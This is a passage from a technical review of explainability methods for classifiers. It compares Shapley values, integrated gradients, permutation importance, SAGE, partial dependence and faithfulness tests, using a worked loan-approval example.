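| | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 | −3/8 |
| B | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 | −3/8 |

Each row sums to −3/8 because both applicants got 0 and the average output is 3/8. B's income counts more than B's debt or lack of a guarantor, which makes sense because that income alone guarantees the rejection. The numbers measure how much each value contributed to the difference between the applicant's output and the average.

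Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values into wide use with a method called SHAP. They consider all explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number per variable, and they ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the numbers for the variables add up to the output.
- Missingness: a variable that is missing from the observation gets 0.
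- Consistency: if a model changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whichever other variables are present, its number does not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three properties, but the proof takes v as given. If we define a missing variable differently, v changes and we get different Shapley values, which also have all three properties.

The formula needs an average for each of 2^d sets, so programs usually estimate it. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's own procedure does this if the weights are right. A copy that keeps s of d parts must have a weight proportional to

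(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of d. These weights are largest for copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing, whereas LIME's usual weights favour copies close to the original.

Estimates of Shapley values can be poor. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, computed exact values for small classifiers and compared them with the output of the SHAP software. The order of the variables was almost never the same in both.

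### Following a path from a baseline

Neural networks with smooth scores allow a method that takes less computation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) first shows how gradients fail where a function is flat. In its example, a function of one variable x rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method attributes none of the output to x, although x is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

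Integrated gradients corrects this by choosing a baseline x′, such as an entirely black image, and averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the observation:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole increase in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the observation and the output for the baseline. They answer the question of how the score built up as the baseline turned into this observation.

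Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however different they are inside. Integrated gradients and the plain gradient meet this requirement, but two popular methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, do not. They pass the score back through the network one layer at a time, so the result can depend on how the computation is divided among the layers. This is a serious fault if the question concerns only the inputs and the output, as with the two equivalent pregnancy classifiers in Darwiche's example.

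Among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the observation, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable variables alike. Shapley values also do this, by averaging over many paths that each change one variable at a time. But the two methods can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the observation is (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, along which x₁ is the smaller variable, so it attributes the whole increase of 1 to x₁. If the variables change one at a time, the output rises only when the last one changes. Each variable is last in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

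The practical argument for integrated gradients over Shapley values is clearer. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 variables, so following just one of the Shapley paths takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300.

### Compared with whom?

The baseline can matter as much as the method. A program can compute Shapley values against a single reference case by giving every hidden variable that case's value. For A, this produces very different answers:

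| A compared with | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved applicant with (1, 1, 1) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| A rejected applicant with (0, 1, 1) | +2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Applicant B (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The three approved rows, on average | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| All eight rows, on average | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 | −3/8 |

The last line is the mean of eight comparisons, one with each row of the lender's table. In the comparisons with applicants who have a sufficient income, A's income gets 0 because it is the same as theirs. Its +5/24 comes entirely from the comparisons with applicants whose income is insufficient, all of whom the classifier rejected.

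A rejected applicant usually wants to know what distinguishes them from people who were approved, so the three approved rows are the better baseline for them. Against that baseline, A's income contributes nothing, and the debt and the missing guarantor contribute equally to the rejection. A bank that wants to know how A differs from its applicants in general would use all applicants as the baseline. Neither baseline is more accurate, but an attribution reported without its baseline doesn't show what A is being compared with.

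If the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients gives black pixels no credit, even if the network recognises an object by its dark parts. The formula multiplies the average slope by xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is zero for every black pixel. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other common baselines, including the average input, a random sample of training cases and a blurred copy of the image.

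### Inputs that go together

When a program hides some variables, its designer also has to choose whether their replacement values must be consistent with the values that stay fixed. Suppose the lender also records whether each applicant has a permanent job. The classifier ignores this entry, but the applicants with permanent jobs are exactly those with a sufficient income.

One option is to break the correlation by drawing the hidden values without regard to the fixed ones. The job then gets exactly 0, because changing it never changes the output, and A's other values stay as they were. The second option is to keep the correlation by averaging only over applicants who match the fixed values. Revealing that A has a permanent job then raises the average output, since it implies that A's income is sufficient. The two options give:

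| | Income | Job | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation broken | +0.21 | 0 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Correlation kept | +0.14 | +0.14 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Sarpong and Commey note that the two options agree only if the inputs are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the correlations kept, but several of their estimation methods assume independence, which breaks the correlations. Users may therefore not know whether their SHAP values keep the correlations.

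Breaking correlations can produce unrealistic cases, such as an applicant with a sufficient income and no permanent job, a drawback that Molnar and colleagues noted for probing in general. Keeping correlations avoids these cases but requires estimating how the hidden inputs vary for every combination of fixed ones, which is difficult with many variables.

As Chen and colleagues argued, the right choice depends on what the user needs to know. Suppose the extra variable were ethnicity instead of employment. An auditor could correctly conclude from a value of 0 that the classifier ignores ethnicity, and from +0.14 that ethnicity is still associated with the classifier's decisions.

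Because there are so many choices, methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. That alone doesn't show that any method is wrong, because the methods may measure different things.

### Can a variable count if no reason includes it?

A's income has a Shapley value of +5/24, although it is irrelevant to the rejection because it appears in none of A's sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva consider any nonzero value for an irrelevant variable misleading. Their more serious objection is that an irrelevant variable can appear more important than a relevant one.

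This doesn't happen to A when all rows are equally likely, but it does in a more realistic population. Suppose half of all applicants have a sufficient income, half have low debt and only 5% have a guarantor, all independently. A's Shapley values are then about +0.13 for income, −0.37 for debt and −0.03 for the guarantor. In absolute value, income counts more than four times as much as the guarantor. Yet A would be approved with a guarantor, and couldn't be approved by changing income alone. The guarantor's value is small because so few applicants have one that lacking one barely distinguishes A from the average applicant.

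*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) gives an even more extreme example. A classifier returns class 3 whenever its first input is 1. Otherwise, it returns class 4 if the second input is 1 and class 0 if it is not. The observation (1, 1) is in class 3, and only a change to the first input could alter that. Yet the first input has a Shapley value of 0, and the second has 1/2.

This example is weak because it averages the class numbers 0, 3 and 4 as if they were amounts. If the classes are just names, the average has no meaning. If the output is instead 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, the first input correctly gets 1/2 and the second gets 0.

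The general criticism holds without such numbering. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the wrong order can also occur in functions with only yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, for any number of variables. It also occurs outside specially built examples. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* examined a published medical decision tree with nine variables, such as neck stiffness and vomiting, and found an irrelevant variable ranked above a relevant one in 151 of the 768 possible cases.

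*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the sets over which the formula averages. Every group of participants is a possible team in Shapley's original setting, but the paper argues that some sets of variables should not count at all in an explanation.

The obvious reply is that Shapley values and sufficient reasons answer different questions. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge a similar objection to earlier work, that some methods aim to rank variables by importance and not to select the relevant ones. Marques-Silva (2026) illustrates the difference in a talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A classifier returns 1 if at least one of four inputs is 1, and the observation is (0, 0, 0, 1). The fourth input alone guarantees the class, and Marques-Silva calls the other three "absolutely unimportant". If all rows are equally likely, the fourth input has a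 Shapley value of about +0.23 and each of the others about −0.06. The negative values are correct, because learning that the first input is 0 lowers the chance of class 1 from 15/16 to 14/16. They describe how each input would change someone's expectation before they saw the rest, which has no bearing on what guaranteed the class.

This reply successfully defends the mathematics, but not the way people use the numbers. If A sees a chart in which income is large and the guarantor is tiny, A will probably think that a guarantor would make little difference. The critics warn that such charts can mislead people about causes. That warning is justified when the user wants to know why the class was certain or what would change it, but it is much weaker when the user wants to know how a case differs from the average.

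Researchers have proposed replacements whose scores are consistent with relevance. One keeps Shapley's formula but redefines v(S) as 1 if the fixed values guarantee the class and 0 if they do not. A's debt and lack of a guarantor then get 1/2 each, and income gets 0. For B, income gets 2/3 and the other two variables get 1/6 each. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions other replacements that use power indices, which political scientists developed to measure a voter's influence on the result of a vote.

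Such scores no longer depend on how common each kind of applicant is, but computing them requires many checks of whether a set of values guarantees the class, and these checks take hours on large networks. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any definition of Shapley values that respects relevance is unlikely to be fast to compute, even for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly.

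## What role does each input variable play in the classifier as a whole?

Income counted in A's favour and against B, so neither attribution describes what the classifier does with income in general. Averaging the attributions over many cases can hide the answer too, as the iris example showed. It helps to decide first what we want to know. Someone who asks what a guarantor does in the lender's classifier might mean any of these questions:

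- Does the classifier use this variable at all?
- How much of the classifier's accuracy depends on it?
- In which direction does it move the output?
- Does a class require a particular value of it?

### Shuffling one variable

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, addresses the first two questions. We measure the classifier's error on a set of cases with known labels, shuffle one variable's values among the cases, and measure the error again. The score for variable j is the average increase:

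importance of j = (1/N) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ].

Here N is the number of cases, yᵢ is the label of case i, and L measures how wrong an output is. For a classifier, L can be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one.

The lender's table does not show who repaid, so we can use the classifier's own outputs as labels. The error before shuffling is then 0, and a variable's score is the share of outputs that change when its values are shuffled. With all eight rows equally likely, shuffling gives an applicant a different income value half the time. This changes the output only if the applicant has low debt or a guarantor, as three quarters of applicants do, so income scores 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. A different debt value changes the output only for applicants with a sufficient income and no guarantor, so debt scores 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The guarantor variable also scores 1/8.

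The score's meaning depends on the choice of labels. With the classifier's own outputs as labels, every change counts as an error, so a positive score shows that the classifier uses the variable. With real outcomes as labels, the score shows how much accuracy depends on the variable, and it can be zero or negative if the classifier uses the variable badly. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling the variable's values by the error before. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling does not change the error. The ratio can fall below 1, for example if a model treats a variable as raising the outcome when the variable lowers it.

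### Dividing up the accuracy

Permutation importance changes one variable while the classifier still has all the others. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out that methods that leave out one variable at a time can miss a lot. If two variables carry the same information, a model retrained without one of them does just as well, so both seem unimportant. Testing each variable alone underrates variables that are useful only together.

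Their method, SAGE, considers every set of variables. It measures how much a set S reduces the error:

v(S) = (error when everyone gets the average output) − (error when the model knows only the variables in S).

SAGE finds the model's output when only the variables in S are known by averaging the outputs over all cases with the same values for those variables. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the total reduction in loss among the variables. Unlike SHAP, which divides up a single output, SAGE divides up the model's accuracy over a whole population.

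For the lender, we can measure the error as the squared difference from the classifier's own output. Giving everyone the average output of 3/8 leads to an error of 15/64. The sets of variables reduce it by these amounts:

| Known variables | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Income | 9/64 |
| Debt, or guarantor | 1/64 |
| Income and debt, or income and guarantor | 11/64 |
| Debt and guarantor | 3/64 |
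| All three | 15/64 |

The SAGE values are 31/192 for income and 7/192 each for debt and the guarantor, or about 69%, 16% and 16% of the total. Income scores more than four times as high as debt under SAGE, compared with three times under shuffling, because SAGE also counts how informative a variable is when no others are known. On that measure, income scores nine times as high as debt.

With many variables, there are too many sets to check, so programs sample them. Covert and colleagues' program also fills in missing variables without regard to the known ones, which breaks the correlations between them and changes some of the method's properties. This version is "marginal SAGE" in the R package *xplainfi* (2026).

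### Which way does the output move?

Neither score has a direction. A partial dependence plot shows one by setting a variable to the same value in every case, leaving the other variables alone, and averaging the outputs:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with xⱼ = v).

If we give every applicant a sufficient income, the classifier approves 3/4 of them, and if we give everyone an insufficient income, it approves none. It approves 1/2 if everyone has low debt and 1/4 if everyone has high debt. Having a guarantor has the same effect as having low debt.

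Low debt changes the decision from rejection to approval for applicants with a sufficient income and no guarantor, and changes nothing for the others, so the average rise of 1/4 does not describe any single applicant. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots show this by drawing a separate line for each applicant. A's line for debt rises from 0 to 1, while B's stays at 0.

Averages can even hide an effect completely. Suppose a classifier returns 1 exactly when two independent yes/no inputs differ, and each input is 1 half the time. The partial dependence plot of each input is flat at 1/2, as it would be if the input had no effect. In each input's ICE plot, half the lines rise from 0 to 1 and the other half fall from 1 to 0.

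### When shuffling creates impossible cases

So far the lender's three inputs have been independent. Suppose instead that applicants have low debt exactly when they have a guarantor, so D always equals G. Only four of the eight rows then occur, and we again take them as equally likely. Shuffling debt still changes 1/8 of the outputs, but every change comes from moving an applicant from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), a row that never occurs. Redrawing each applicant's debt from applicants with the same guarantor status changes no outputs.

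We know what the lender's classifier does in the row (1, 1, 0), but a learned classifier would have to extrapolate to it. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They measured the damage on artificial data where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. The first five variables had a weight of 1, the ninth had a weight of 1.2, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. With 2,000 cases, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked the first two variables above the other three with a weight of 1, and often above the ninth. The ranking was correct for linear models, and for all three kinds of model when the variables were independent. The problem therefore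 arises only when inputs are correlated and the model is flexible enough to make strange predictions where it has no data.

In a smaller test, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. Where there was data, the random forest's predictions followed x₁. In the empty corners, where one variable was high and the other low, they depended on both. Shuffling x₂ moved many cases into those corners, which made x₂ seem important.

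Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, restrict the shuffling. Their first method works as follows:

1. Convert each variable's values to positions on a normal curve, according to their rank.
2. Predict the chosen variable from all the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors among the cases.
4. Add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale.

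This method keeps the part of the chosen variable that the other variables predict and shuffles only the remainder. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted variables are jointly normal. Joint normality is a strong assumption for data with many categories or strict rules.

Partial dependence plots have the same problem with impossible cases, because they also combine one value with everyone's other values. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposes accumulated local effects (ALE) plots instead. To draw one, a program divides the variable's range into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it moves the variable from the lower end to the upper end and records how much the output changes. It averages these changes within each interval and adds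 up the averages from left to right. For a smooth score, this approximates

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂xⱼ | xⱼ = t ] dt, from the lowest value of xⱼ to x.

For example, suppose the score is x₁ · x₂, and the two inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but equal in every real case. Three ways of plotting the effect of x₁ give three curves:

| Method | Curve for x₁ | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x/2 | Combines each x₁ with every x₂, including impossible pairs such as (1, 0) |
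| Average output of real cases with x₁ = x | x² | Attributes the effect of x₂ to x₁ as well |
| Accumulated local effects | x²/2 | Adds up small changes near real cases |

The ALE curves for x₁ and x₂ add up to x², which is the score of a real case. ALE doesn't help with the lender's yes/no inputs, because the smallest possible change in one spans its whole range.

### True to the model or true to the data?

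When D always equals G, the lender could shorten its rule to "approve if I = 1 and D = 1". Every applicant who exists would get the same decision as before. The importance scores for the two rules are:

| | Shuffling, original rule | Shuffling, short rule | Redrawing given the other inputs, either rule | Share of SAGE total, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/9 |
| Debt | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2/9 |
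| Guarantor | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2/9 |

Plain shuffling distinguishes the rules and correctly shows that the short one doesn't use the guarantor. The other two methods use only cases that occur, where the rules give the same results. Redrawing gives 0 to both debt and the guarantor because each is redundant once we know the other. SAGE with correlations kept gives both equal credit, even though the short rule never uses the guarantor.

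Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for an importance score to credit variables the model does not use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes axioms for importance scores and objects that SAGE violates one of them because it can credit such variables. Covert and colleagues had already described this property of SAGE as desirable in some cases. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) finds serious shortcomings in both kinds of score and notes that they often differ drastically when inputs are highly correlated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two for Shapley values as a controversy.

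Chen and colleagues argued that the choice depends on the user's purpose, and they also tested this on health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body-mass index. Attributions that kept the correlations between variables still gave credit to body-mass index. An auditor could use such attributions to look for indirect dependence, although they acknowledge that simpler checks of correlation would also work.

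The lender's table shows that the choice of global score also depends on the purpose, since no score in it serves all three purposes below. Someone who wants to know whether the code refers to guarantors needs plain shuffling. Someone who wants to drop a question from the application form needs redrawing, which shows what is redundant. Redrawing tests one question at a time, so the two zeros do not mean that the lender can drop both. Someone who wants to know which facts about applicants go with approval can use SAGE with correlations kept.

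The example also shows that a variable's importance can depend on which model the developer chose. A third rule, "approve if I = 1 and G = 1", fits the same applicants just as well, and under it guarantors score 1/4 and debt scores 0. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. For guarantors, the range over the three rules is 0 to 1/4.

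They applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a secret formula to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. They looked for models that predicted its scores well and measured how much such models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and the variables that stand in for them are probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without the formula.

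### Variables that help without being informative

A variable can be essential to a classifier and yet reveal nothing about the class on its own. Suppose y is the true class, +1 or −1, and a sensor measures it with an error e, so that x₁ = y + e. A second sensor measures only the error, so x₂ = e. If e is also +1 or −1, independently of y, there are four equally likely cases:

| y | e | x₁ = y + e | x₂ = e | x₁ − x₂ |
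|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The formula x₁ − x₂ always gives the correct class. Knowing only x₂ doesn't help, because both of its values are equally common in the two classes. Knowing only x₁ determines the class in two of the four cases, and the other two must be guessed, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it removes noise from x₁.

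Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model then uses age to work out whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. The loan model that uses age only to correct other variables does the same.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for how common methods treat suppressor variables. Permutation importance and partial dependence both give them a role, and so do most of the local methods. In the four-case example, where the classifier returns the sign of x₁ − x₂, shuffling x₁ makes half the outputs wrong and shuffling x₂ makes a quarter wrong. The partial dependence of the score on x₂ is −x₂, so a reader of the plot might think a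 low x₂ indicates class +1. SAGE keeps the correlations between the variables but still assigns 1/4 of the accuracy to x₂ and 3/4 to x₁.

Haufe and colleagues consider this a basic failure. They argue that a method should assign importance to a variable only if it is statistically associated with the true class, and that people rely on this whenever they use importance scores to check a model against expert knowledge or to make discoveries. A doctor who sees age near the top of the list may conclude that the disease depends on age, or that the model is faulty, and both conclusions would be wrong. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that attributions alone are not enough to tell a suppressor from a shortcut, a pattern such as a watermark that predicts the class in the training data but has no lasting connection with it.

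One method avoids this by measuring how each variable covaries with the model's output, instead of how the output responds to the variable. For a linear model, the score of variable j is the covariance of xⱼ and f(x). In the example, f(x) equals y, which is independent of x₂, so x₂ gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to single outputs of non-linear models. Its method fits a linear model around the case, as LIME does, and then converts the weights into similar scores. On a benchmark of artificial images, it gave suppressors less credit than other methods did.

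The criticism is right about discovery, but crediting x₂ is not an error when the aim is to find which inputs the classifier depends on. An engineer who removed the second sensor because it had a score of 0 would lower the accuracy from 100% to 75%. Permutation importance measures the classifier's dependence on its inputs, whereas the covariance describes the data.

### What every member of a class has in common

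The last of the four questions is whether a class requires a particular value. Every approved row in the lender's table has I = 1, so approval requires a sufficient income. No value of debt or of the guarantor is common to all approved rows, and no value of any variable is common to all rejected rows.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, call such a condition a global necessary reason. It is a condition φ that every observation in class c satisfies:

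if f(x) = c, then x satisfies φ, for every possible x.

This is close to the type with the same name in Amgoud and Cooper's classification, but Calautti and colleagues also allow comparisons between variables, such as "the first two inputs are equal". Anyone who wants to be in the class must meet the condition in such a reason, and breaking that condition is enough to avoid the class. A condition such as "the applicant is male" for loan approval would reveal a bias.

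An observation can meet a necessary condition for a class without being in the class. Applicant A, for example, has a sufficient income and is still rejected. The full rule for approval also requires "low debt or a guarantor", but Calautti and colleagues don't allow "or" in conditions, because a condition could then list every member of the class, which would be exact but far too long to read. Without "or", some classes have only the empty condition, which every observation satisfies. The lender's rejections are one such class, even when conditions can compare variables with each other.

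To find the most informative condition, a program starts with an empty condition and adds each equation or inequality that all members of the class satisfy, unless it follows from those already added. With n yes/no inputs, there are only about n² candidates to check. Each check is fast for linear classifiers, decision trees and decision diagrams (trees whose branches can rejoin), but for neural networks it is as hard as checking a sufficient reason.

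### A few variables that nearly settle the class

Bassan and colleagues define a global reason as a set of variables rather than a condition on their values. A set is a global sufficient reason in the strict sense if, for every observation, the values of its variables guarantee the class. The only minimal set of this kind consists of all variables that ever affect the class. For the lender it is {I, D, G}. This answers the first question, whether the classifier uses a variable at all, but for a large classifier the set may include nearly every input.

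The probabilistic version is more useful. Pick an observation x at random, then pick another, z, that has the same values for the variables in S. The relevance of S is the probability that both get the same class:

relevance(S) = P( f(x) = f(z), given that z matches x on S ).

For the lender, with all rows equally likely, it is:

| Variables in S | Relevance |
|---|---|
| none | 53% |
| debt, or guarantor | 56% |
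| debt and guarantor | 62.5% |
| income | 81% |
| income and debt, or income and guarantor | 87.5% |
| all three | 100% |

If the target is 80%, income alone explains the classifier. But income is irrelevant to A's rejection, and only a quarter of applicants with a sufficient income are rejected. The high average comes mostly from applicants with an insufficient income, who are always rejected. If the target is 85%, there are two equally good answers. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

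Finding a minimal set of variables can still be fast, unlike the same task for a single observation. If the population is a fixed list of cases, a program can do it in polynomial time for any classifier that is fast to run, including a neural network. The program starts with all the variables and removes them one at a time, as long as the relevance stays above the target.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object that a list of cases covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs when there are many variables. They consider all possible inputs instead, limit the explanation to k variables, and look for the set with the highest relevance. Their method writes the classifier as a sum of terms, each of which involves a particular group of variables. For the lender, let i, d and g be +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let the output be +1 for approval and −1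 for rejection. Then

output = (−1 + 3i + d + g + id + ig − dg − idg) / 4.

The squares of the eight coefficients add up to 1. To get the relevance of a set of variables, we add up the squared coefficients of the terms that involve only those variables, add 1, and divide by 2. For income, these terms are −1/4 and 3i/4, whose squared coefficients sum to 10/16, so the relevance is (1 + 10/16)/2 = 13/16, or 81%. Koriche and Bounia's program estimates the large coefficients by running the classifier on chosen inputs. It then discards variables that appear only in terms with small coefficients and tries every set of up to k of the remaining variables.

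The program can find variables that matter only in combination, which a step-by-step search that adds one variable at a time can miss. In a test on artificial classifiers with such variables, the step-by-step search usually stopped too early, while the program found the right set every time. On neural networks trained on nine real data sets with 8 to 20 variables, the program found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, and the step-by-step search did so in 211. But in these runs the step-by-step search was never more than 1.8 percentage points of relevance below the best set, and it took a fraction of a second. The program took 4 to 41 minutes to find sets of five variables on the five data sets with reported times. The extra computation therefore seems worthwhile mainly when strong interactions are likely.

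The method also assumes that the inputs are independent. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, the best set of three yes/no inputs was whether the person is over 31, whether they have more than two earlier offences, and whether they are under 25. This set had a relevance of about 86%. Because the method treats the two age inputs as independent, the calculation includes people who are both over 31 and under 25.

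## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the classifier?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier computes, and plausible if it matches what a person expects. Anyone can check whether an explanation of the lender's classifier is faithful by comparing it with the classifier's eight rows. Nobody can do that for a network that classifies photographs, so people tend to ask whether the explanation is plausible instead. That is a poor test of faithfulness, because "Low risk because the patient has asthma" was faithful to the pneumonia model even though any doctor would have found it absurd.

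The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) notes that there is no reason to assume a model's reasons for a decision resemble a person's, so truthful explanations of an implausible model score low on plausibility. A false explanation that seems plausible is harder to notice. A map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks right even if the network relied on the grass. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) calls both expert approval and agreement between explanation methods circular, because neither compares the explanation with the model.

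### Removing what the explanation names

The most common tests remove the variables that an explanation names and watch the score. Let s be the score for the class the observation got, and R the set of named variables. Two of these tests are:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R left).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important variables should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, because the score should stay high when only those variables are kept.

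A program can't leave a gap in the input, so "removing" a value means replacing it. For the lender, we can fill in the values of an approved applicant, (1, 1, 1), and let s be 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval:

| Applicant and explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| A: high debt | 1 | 1 |
| A: high debt and no guarantor | 1 | 0 |
| B: insufficient income | 0 | 0 |
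| B: high debt and no guarantor | 0 | 0 |
| B: insufficient income and high debt | 1 | 0 |

"High debt" gets a perfect mark on one test and the worst possible mark on the other. Each of B's two sufficient reasons guarantees the rejection, but both get the worst mark for comprehensiveness because when one is removed, the other still guarantees the rejection.

A third test, infidelity, applies to attributions. It changes the input by random amounts I and checks whether the attributions φ predict the change in the score:

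infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because each test checks a different claim, not because of measurement error. For example, "high debt" can mean that the rejection depended on the debt or that the debt was enough for it. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the explanation means before choosing a test.

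Their main case is the American credit notice. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons, with an approved applicant as the baseline. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley formula splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If the bank has recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

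Ranking variables by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this example. But when two faults are present and either is enough for a penalty, this method gives credit to neither, as with B's scores under EXPLAIN. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects, but they conclude that the baseline should be an applicant close to the standard for approval.

### What goes into the gap

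A more basic problem is that the replacement values can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If part of a photograph is blacked out, the score may fall because the picture is strange, not because the hidden part mattered.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a standard image network by deletion. This test replaces pixels in order, starting with those the method ranks highest, and a method does better the faster the network's score falls. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on whether the pixels were replaced with black, noise, a local average or one of several other fillings.

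Even with a linear model, s = w·x + b, which explanation method does best depends on how the test changes the pixels. Replacing pixel i with zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so methods that rank pixels by that product, including integrated gradients, do best. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, so the plain gradient does best.

The reverse test, insertion, starts from an image made entirely of filling and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The test's rankings were more stable, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues found no existing filling that both removed the information and kept the image realistic. They generate a filling for each network by searching for an image that leaves the network's last layer of features close to zero, and they report a better compromise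 between the two aims.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the classifier's output instead of the image. They show a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumour". When they black out irrelevant parts, the network returns "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Blacking out parts of scans in general shifts the network's output systematically towards "healthy". LIME and SHAP run the classifier on thousands of inputs with parts removed, so this shift affects their explanations as well as the tests of those explanations.

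The correction is one linear step after the classifier. If z is the list of raw class scores, the corrected scores are

R(z) = Wz + b.

A program chooses W and b so that the corrected output for a blanked input matches the class that the classifier gave the complete input. The classifier stays the same, and the fitting cannot get stuck on a solution that is worse than the best one. Sridhar and colleagues tested this on eight medical data sets of images, text and tables. The correction often removed more of the drift than retraining the whole model on blanked inputs, though retraining did better on the brain scans.

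LIME and SHAP rankings for the brain scans also got better sufficiency scores after the correction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sufficiency scores are higher when a model keeps its class with most of the input blank, and the correction trains it to do that. The explanations also now describe the corrected classifier, not the original one, which returns "healthy" for a partly covered scan.

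### Retraining the classifier, or scrambling it

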